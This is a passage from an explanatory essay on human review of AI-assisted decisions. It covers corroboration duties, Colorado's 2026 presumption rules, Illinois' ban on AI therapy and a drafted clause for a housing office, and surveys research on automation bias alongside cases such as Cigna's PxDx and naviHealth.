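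Corroborating an output means finding support for it in something else, so a manager who only rereads a score and agrees with it hasn't corroborated it. If a warehouse system reports that a packer stopped working for 40 minutes, and the manager finds the same gap in the scanner log, the log isn't independent support, because the system took its figure from it. If the scanner's battery had failed, both would be wrong in the same way. The manager would learn more by checking the maintenance record or the number of parcels that left the packing station, or by asking the packer.

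This is the most serious objection to a corroboration rule, and drafting can answer much of it. A statute can require corroborating information from outside the system and the data it used. California's earlier bill, SB 7 of 2025, gave examples of the other information a reviewer might gather, including supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and interviews with witnesses. It would also have required employers to give written notice of automated systems across a much wider range of employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things to notice duties that would have covered even innocuous tools, and SB 947 is its narrower successor.

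Even independent evidence can mislead if the person looks only for support. Most workers have had a bad week at some point, and a manager looking for one will find it in the file. English public law has a more neutral duty, which comes from a 1976 case. The Education Secretary had ordered Tameside council to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools that its newly elected majority wanted to change, and the House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it.

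The *Tameside* duty binds every public body, whether or not it uses AI. An officer who relies on a machine's summary to refuse a housing application, when the file obviously lacks a payslip, may have failed to make a reasonable inquiry. Under the duty, the officer should look for whatever would answer the question, including evidence against the recommendation. But the duty is easy to satisfy, because the officer chooses how far to inquire and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. The applicant has to bring the case and prove it, and the duty does not bind private employers or landlords.

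A human check does not necessarily meet a public body's other duties either. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by failing to investigate whether its facial recognition software was biased. Officers looked at every match before acting, which the court considered a useful safeguard but no substitute for testing the software. Parliament considered the limits of human oversight again in a September 2026 report. Claimants can already use the *Tameside* duty because it needs no new statute.

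### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

A rejected job applicant in Colorado can't tell whether the recruiter relied on an AI score or ignored it, so the state presumes that the score mattered unless the employer shows otherwise.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals and replaces a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. The new Act applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, homes, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers a system whose output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people, scoring them or narrowing the choice.

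If both tests are met, the organisation must notify people that it uses the system. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the system's part in the decision, help the person correct inaccurate data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can't demand a correction of the score itself. The Act doesn't require a person to make the original decision, so an employer that performs these duties may still let software reject applicants.

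#### What triggers the presumption

The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, contain the presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 applies when a system produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the organisation reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". A recruiter who sees a match score on the screen therefore triggers the presumption, whatever they then do with the score.

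Earlier drafts were narrower in one respect. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's account of the August draft, lists three conditions for the presumption. The output had to concern the individual, the decision-maker had to review it or see only data that it had screened, and it had to be consistent with the final outcome. The adopted wording that Staney quotes drops the consistency condition, but lets an employer use a decision that went against the output as evidence to rebut the presumption. An employer who hires someone with a low score is therefore now subject to the presumption and has to rebut it, which should be easy.

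The words "before or during" seem to leave employers a lawful way to avoid the presumption. A manager who decides first and opens the score afterwards has not reviewed the score in time to trigger it. That would be a good result, since the manager's judgment would be independent of the machine. However, the employer might have to prove the order of events, and a filter that had already removed most of the candidates could still have affected the outcome under the Act's definition.

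The Act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review. If a reviewer refuses an application because an AI-written summary left something out, the reviewer may never have seen a score, so the applicant may get neither a notice nor a review.

#### What rebuts it

The rules list the evidence that can rebut the presumption. According to Staney, the employer can show that the person who decided:

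- made an independent review of "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the Act's term for automated decision-making technology);
- had the time reasonably necessary for that review;
- had the authority to carry it out;
- had enough expertise in the subject.

These overlap with Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, but Colorado makes the employer produce evidence that the reviewer had enough time, skill and authority.

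Staney describes the hiring example in Rule 6.3. Before choosing whom to hire, a manager reads samples of the candidates' work, talks to each of them and checks the scores the AI system gave them. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the manager has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

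Suppose the manager in the example thought carefully about the interviews but was also impressed by a score of 94. The score may well have decided the choice between two good candidates, in which case it did affect the outcome. Evidence of time, authority and independent reading shows only that the manager was able to decide without the score. The rule accepts this evidence because nothing better is usually available, and because an employer that can produce it has at least arranged for a person to look at the candidates.

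California's privacy regulations take effect on the same day but would treat this manager differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a business if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager who interviews everyone would meet that test, so the employer would owe candidates nothing under those rules. In Colorado, the presumption would apply to the same employer until it produced its records.

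#### Notices, deadlines and human review

An employer that can't rebut the presumption, or doesn't try, has to meet a series of deadlines. Staney gives them from the adopted rules:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Tell the rejected candidate what part the system played | 30 days from the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
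| Complete the human review | 45 days |

A candidate rejected on 1 March might hear about the system on 31 March, ask for a review the same day and get the result on 15 May. By then somebody else has probably started the job. The wait matters less for a bank account or an insurance policy, because the company can still provide one after the review.

Under the Act, "meaningful human review" requires a trained reviewer with authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer also may not "default to the system output". This condition directly prohibits rubber-stamping, but it concerns the reviewer's state of mind, which the result of a review doesn't reveal.

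Under the rules, AI also "may not assist" in the review, so an organisation must be able to prove that its reviewer worked without it. Colorado is stricter about the review than about the first decision, where an employer may use as much AI as it likes. The stricter rule makes sense because a candidate who asks for a person's view has already been assessed by AI.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would also have required the rejection notice to describe any human reviewer's role. In one of its examples, an employer gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. A candidate would learn far more from a notice like that than from "a member of our team reviewed your application".

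A busy employer may find it quicker to accept the presumption than to rebut it. The company with five warehouse vacancies rejected 1,195 people, and reading the 920 applications that nobody had opened would have taken about 77 hours. If it instead sends every rejected applicant a notice and one in twenty asks for a review, it will have about 60 reviews to do, which at 15 minutes each will take 15 hours. The company saves 62 hours, and most of the rejected applicants still have no human decision, though they now know they can ask for one.

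#### Objections from business and from consumer groups

Crenshaw (2026) makes the US Chamber of Commerce's case against the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under that draft, an output had to be consistent with the outcome to trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as an accurate system, but on independent grounds, falls under the presumption because both were right. In Crenshaw's view, the rule would therefore penalise accuracy and give employers less reason to pay for human review. Crenshaw also considers the rule inconsistent with the statute, which requires that the output affect the outcome.

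The point about correlation is correct, since careful and careless reviewers may both agree with an accurate system. But this also supports a presumption, because an applicant can't tell from the agreement how carefully the reviewer worked, while the employer can find out. The adopted wording avoids the charge of confusing correlation with causation because it no longer relies on agreement, and presumes influence even where the person and the machine disagreed.

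Crenshaw's point about incentives is harder to answer. A company that pays for careful review avoids the Act's duties only if it also pays to document that review, and it can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the Attorney General. Staney expects few recruiting teams to be ready. Recruiters have recorded how fast they fill jobs, and Staney, after 20 years in the career, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they chose a candidate.

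Other business groups object to the rule's breadth and timetable. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted Colorado to raise its threshold towards California's, arguing that almost any output can be more than a trivial factor. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have as little as two months between the final rules and the start date to find and train reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and set up a way to track their work. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints at the public hearing on 26 October, and concern about conflicts with existing laws. The Attorney General adopted the rules six weeks before they were due to apply, which was close to AFSA's estimate.

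Consumer groups, by contrast, asked for stronger rules. They included EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, who argues that people invited to appeal also need to know the grounds for the decision so that they can find what is wrong with it. Thornhill also asked for records of what human reviewers considered. The adopted rules give an employer a strong reason to keep such records when it wants to rebut the presumption, but less reason to keep them for the later review, where they would matter most to the person who asked for it.

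#### The hold on enforcement

Nobody can yet enforce any of this. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on its side. Colorado's Attorney General agreed to a pause while the legislature rewrote the law. The resulting court order of 27 April, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), bars the state from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days to make that request once the rules for the law, or for any replacement, are final.

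If the period began on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December 2026. Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the period may begin later. The Act will take effect on 1 January in any case, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects companies from penalties and investigation for violations during the pause. If the court had still not ruled, an employer that ignored the presumption in January would therefore face no penalty for it, even if the state later won.

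Once enforcement begins, companies will have 60 days to cure a violation. This works better for a missing notice, which an employer can send late, than for a missing human judgment, because the employer can't go back and give a manager time to consider a candidate it has already rejected.

### Banning AI from a role

Illinois took the most direct approach in August 2025, when it passed a law that bars AI in psychotherapy from making independent therapeutic decisions, communicating with clients as a therapist would, or detecting their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they need the client's consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Colorado's own limits on AI in psychotherapy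 took effect on 12 August 2026, according to National Law Review.

A ban is easier to check than a rule about how people decide, because an inspector who finds a chatbot conducting a session doesn't need to know how carefully anyone supervised it. A ban also works equally well whether legislators were worried about errors, dignity or both.

The main dispute is then over what falls within the role. The Illinois law doesn't apply to self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, so a company can sell much the same conversation as "wellness coaching" and argue that the ban doesn't cover it. The law is also weak on treatment plans, where it goes back to requiring review and approval. A busy therapist can approve an AI-written plan as quickly as a housing officer can sign a refusal.

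Bans also do harm that the other forms avoid. A ban forbids AI from doing the work but doesn't supply a person to do it, so someone who can't afford a therapist may lose a source of help without getting a human one. A legislature should find out whether enough therapists, judges or officers are available before passing a ban.

### A clause for the housing office

The six forms can be combined, because they govern different parts of the process. Suppose the housing office wants to reserve refusals of applicants as "unsuitable as a tenant". It could adopt a rule such as this:

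1. An officer decides every refusal for unsuitability before the office sends it.
2. The officer first reads the application and its evidence, and invites the applicant to answer any concern.
3. The officer may not rely on a fact that comes from an AI system without checking it against a source outside that system.
4. If an applicant disputes that an officer decided, the office has to show that one did.
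5. If the office can't show this, the refusal has no effect and another officer decides the case afresh.

The first line follows the Platform Work Directive, and the second describes the work that the directive leaves undefined. The third requires corroboration from outside the system's own data. The fourth puts the burden of proof on the office, as Colorado does, but does not first require evidence that the officer saw a score. The last line gives the applicant a decision by a person, which neither a fine nor a cure period would provide.

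The rule takes a lot of staff time. If 60 of the week's 300 refusals are for unsuitability and each takes an hour, the office needs nearly two full-time officers for them alone. The rule also leaves room for dispute about whether an officer considered the case, since an officer can open a file without reading it and invite an answer without considering it. More detailed wording would not solve that. If the rule required 20 minutes on each file, officers could comply by keeping the file open for 20 minutes without reading it.

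## What happens when people review AI recommendations

An officer who has plenty of time for each file may still approve whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists were studying this behaviour long before offices had AI systems, and there is now considerable evidence about how often reviewers notice a machine's mistakes.

### Why attention falls

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges for faults. The participants noticed about four-fifths of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges missed very few.

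Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later work in 2010 and explained the effect by how people divide their attention. People with several jobs to do shift their attention from the one a machine usually does well to those that nobody else will do. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions to check the machine reliably prevented it.

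A housing officer would understandably do the same. One recommendation in 20 is wrong and each file takes 15 minutes to read, so the officer finds one mistake for every five hours of reading, on average. An officer who approves everything is right 95% of the time, and has time to answer the phone and finish work early. Kasneci and Kasneci expect reliance to keep growing in such conditions, because each routine success encourages it and serious failures are too rare to correct it. They present this as a hypothesis, without data of their own, but it fits what happened in the simulated cockpit.

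Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Most experiments test only the first kind of mistake. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public, and reports that participants followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. But participants always received a suggestion, so the experiment could not measure how often they would overlook a problem that the system had not flagged. In the housing office, such a problem might be a medical letter in an applicant's file that the software did not take into account.

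Anchoring is different because it can mislead a reviewer who is paying full attention. Suppose the office scores medical need from 0 to 100, and the system shows 80 for an applicant whose file supports 40. An inattentive reviewer confirms the 80, while an anchored reviewer reads the doctor's letter, adjusts down from 80 and stops at 65. The anchored reviewer has recorded an override, but the score is still 25 points too high. More time should help the inattentive reviewer more than the anchored one, who would probably do better by choosing a score before seeing the system's.

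A draft can influence people in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both their texts and their own views moved towards the opinions the model suggested.

### Wrong advice from language models

Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o whenever they wanted, and all had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered recommendations. The difference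 was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for the doctors who were given errors and 90.5% for the others.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled doctors found the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. They often overcame the bad advice or never looked at it, but despite their training they did much worse than the doctors whose advice was unaltered. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone.

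*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial, in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Doctors who also received cues about the accuracy of the advice scored 7.6 points higher. Those without the cues apparently missed errors they could have caught. Models have improved since both trials and make fewer wrong recommendations, but this also gives busy doctors less reason to look for them.

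People also miss mistakes that take no expertise to find. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. Some had to provide the correct figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, were the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. The participants were online workers with nothing at stake beyond their pay, but an office creates the same incentive if rejecting a suggestion takes more work than approving it.

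Some published rates of automation bias look low because of how the researchers calculated them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the figure was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to correct a mistake. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was correct or agreed with the expert, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgments, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

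A reader study by Dratsch and colleagues does separate the two kinds of advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
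|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rate, but the middle column shows that readers also turned many correct suggestions into wrong ratings. In the set of 40, the suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. Readers with these rates would be right about 62%, 64% and 71% of the time, so only the most experienced would improve on the suggestions, and only slightly. The researchers invented the AI product and made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the study is better evidence of how strongly a trusted suggestion influences a specialist than of how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

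### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and AI did alone and together. The researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much results normally vary, so that they could compare tasks as different as diagnosing a patient and spotting a fake review.

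On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which one that was. If people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
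|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The bird-watchers could recognise the machine's wrong answers, but people who struggled with the hotel reviews could not. If this is right, reviewers improve accuracy less as systems become better than them at the task, which is when organisations are most tempted to offer a reviewer as reassurance.

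If a person has to decide for a reason other than accuracy, though, the fair comparison is between a person with AI advice and a person without it, and the evidence favours giving them the advice.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, of the fifty doctors who took part, those with the model scored a median of 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Greater deference would have helped these doctors, although it harmed the doctors in Pakistan, and the problem in both trials was telling good advice from bad.

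In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the suggestions were biased, much of this benefit disappeared. The less experienced doctors were presumably also the least able to tell when a suggestion was wrong.

The poor average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis may partly reflect how researchers run experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave this feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's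 reasoning, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the data are also consistent with no gain. With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so another difference between the studies could explain the result. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, which is bad news for the housing office. Officers seldom find out that they have wrongly refused someone, because most people who are refused never appeal. The typical experiment, which gives no feedback, may therefore be a fair model of the officer's job.

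### Following advice selectively

Averages can also hide which recommendations people follow. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 554 online participants predicted whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. They also raised their estimates in response to the scores more readily for Black defendants than for white ones.

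In 2021, Green and Chen published a larger experiment, with 2,140 participants. Those who saw a score gave more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain or whom to give a government loan. Green and Chen estimated that this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government aid by 8.3%. A more accurate prediction can therefore lead to a worse decision if the official is supposed to balance risk against something else. The participants were members of the public, so judges or loan officers might react differently.

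*Selective adherence* means following advice when it matches a stereotype and resisting it when it does not. In a study published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands using decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. In their first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. Its participants were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

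The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, officials may become less alert as they forget the scandal.

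The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals with an openly discriminatory AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

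The professionals followed the two systems equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

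The discriminatory system still changed the results. People deciding alone had favoured women, while people using the generic system favoured men. The fair system removed the bias in favour of women but left a bias in favour of Germans. Recommendations that change only a few choices in a hundred can disadvantage a whole group if they always push in the same direction. An inspector who examined the files one by one might find nothing wrong, because no single decision need look as if the person simply followed the system.

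Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair system to suit their own discriminatory preferences, but their analysis supports a milder claim. Personal preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the professionals seem simply to have kept their old biases. In interviews, participants said that they represented their employer's view and would put the company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness. Reviewers may therefore not see it as their job to resist a discriminatory system, even if their organisation relies on them to do so.

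### A second per claim, and a target of one per cent

Outside the laboratory, employers decide how much time reviewers get and what happens to those who disagree with the system. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it, and passes mismatches to a company doctor for refusal. Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds over each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 refusals at a time without opening the files.

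Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment to doctors, and that patients had already had their treatment. Even so, 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical record. The refusals needed a doctor's approval, but the doctors rubber-stamped them. Doctors who received refusals in batches of 50 were using the process as the company built it, so it seems wrong to call them inattentive.

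At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay, staff had time to look at patients but felt pressure to agree with the algorithm. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that the algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days an older patient would need in a rehabilitation centre. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager who let one person stay longer would have to shorten somebody else's stay. Former employees said that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target.

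UnitedHealth says that the tool only guides care and that its medical directors decide on coverage under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients' families sued in 2023. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed refusals, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% does not show how many refusals were wrong. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. A Senate committee reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but it did not establish how much of the rise was due to the tool.

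From 2014, job centres across Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software chose a profile, and the clerk could change it. Clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases nationwide, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. Some lacked time, some worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

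An override rate that low might only mean that the profiles were good. But it also limits how many mistakes reviewers can have corrected by overriding. If housing officers changed 0.58% of 1,000 recommendations and every change was right, they would fix about six of the 50 wrong ones. Nobody knew how many Polish profiles were wrong, or what a correct one was. Clerks who disliked a result could also, in principle, have entered different answers, which would not count as an override. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have put the criteria in a statute, and Poland abandoned the profiling the following year.

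### Replies to patients

Doctors now receive so many messages from patients that hospitals have begun to use AI to draft replies. A doctor or nurse must approve each reply before it is sent, so staff review AI drafts many times a day. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, summarises a study in which 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited.

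In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would edit unsafe AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors answered messages in a simulated inbox, where four of the AI drafts contained errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They may have been less careful because no real patients were involved, but they may also have been more careful because they didn't face the time pressure of a busy clinic.

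In live trials, by contrast, clinicians mostly ignored AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, and clinicians in the live trials used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Low use leaves fewer chances to send a mistake unread, but the figures don't show whether clinicians who used a draft noticed any errors in it. Use may also rise as the drafts improve, since clinicians will have less reason to rewrite them.

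The errors that remain may be harder to see. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that drafts often missed clinical context in an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations. A doctor can spot a wrong dose by reading the draft, but has to remember the patient's kidney disease or open the record to notice that the draft should have mentioned it.

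### Oversight as a way to excuse bad systems

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some emphasised officials' discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green found two flaws in these policies. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require, and by assuming that they can, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that an official makes the final decision, and that official gets the blame when something goes wrong.

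The second flaw does more damage because it affects which systems governments buy. A housing office that had to justify its software without relying on human review might reject a tool that wrongly refuses 30 people a week. If the office believes that officers will catch the mistakes, it may accept the tool without testing whether they do. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to approve or reject the plan.

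The European Union's data protection supervisor has since taken a similar view, warning that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). Researchers have been slow to supply the detail that Green's test would need. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often call for human oversight without saying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

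Green's conclusion about policies is better supported than his conclusion about people. An agency should not assume that its reviewers catch mistakes, and the Polish and American cases show what can happen when nobody checks. But some reviewers do catch them, which is evidence against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms.

### Reviewers who caught the mistakes

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child will later enter foster care. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what those scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong,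 even when it was high and they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the tool should have shown, not necessarily one that was wrong about the child. The study, published in 2020, also can't show that the workers would resist a flaw built into the tool itself. Still, the workers were making real decisions under heavy caseloads, and they did not know that anyone would study how they handled the faulty scores. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history, so a score of 3 beside a caller's account of a badly injured child would have looked odd.

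*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial of AMIE, a medical language model from Google, in which cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists working with the model identified most of these details and made fewer errors overall. A reader could check many of the invented details against the record. For example, the model described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. The doctors could also question the model, which corrected itself when they asked about a mistake.

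Review can be very effective when the reviewer has something definite to compare the output with. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Professional skill seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Five of the nine tested online workers on subjects they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants with no incentive to check.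 But the radiologists who followed bad suggestions were also experts doing a familiar task, as were the doctors in Pakistan.

The successful reviewers all had a separate source of information about the case and the knowledge to interpret it. The call workers had the caller's account, and the cardiologists had the patient's record. The radiologists had the mammogram, but reading one involves judgment, and a confident suggestion could change what they thought they saw. This explanation fits these cases, but it isn't proven, because no experiment has varied all these conditions together. It also can't explain Cigna, where the doctors had medical training and could have opened the records, but had 1.2 seconds and worked for a company where nobody needed them to disagree.

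## Designing the product and the job so that the person decides

The reviewers who caught mistakes had their own evidence about the case and enough time to use it. The people who design the screen and plan the staffing largely determine whether a reviewer has that evidence and time. Teams usually start with the screen.

### Recording the person's judgment first

In *judgment-first review*, the reviewer reads the file and records a view before the software displays its recommendation. A housing officer might enter "refuse, income above the ceiling" and then see that the system recommends approval. The officer can recheck the file before making the final decision.

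The purpose is to keep the reviewer from repeating the system's mistakes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a result from research on software reliability to this problem. The share of cases in which a mistake gets past a checker is

(system's average error rate × checker's average miss rate) + covariance.

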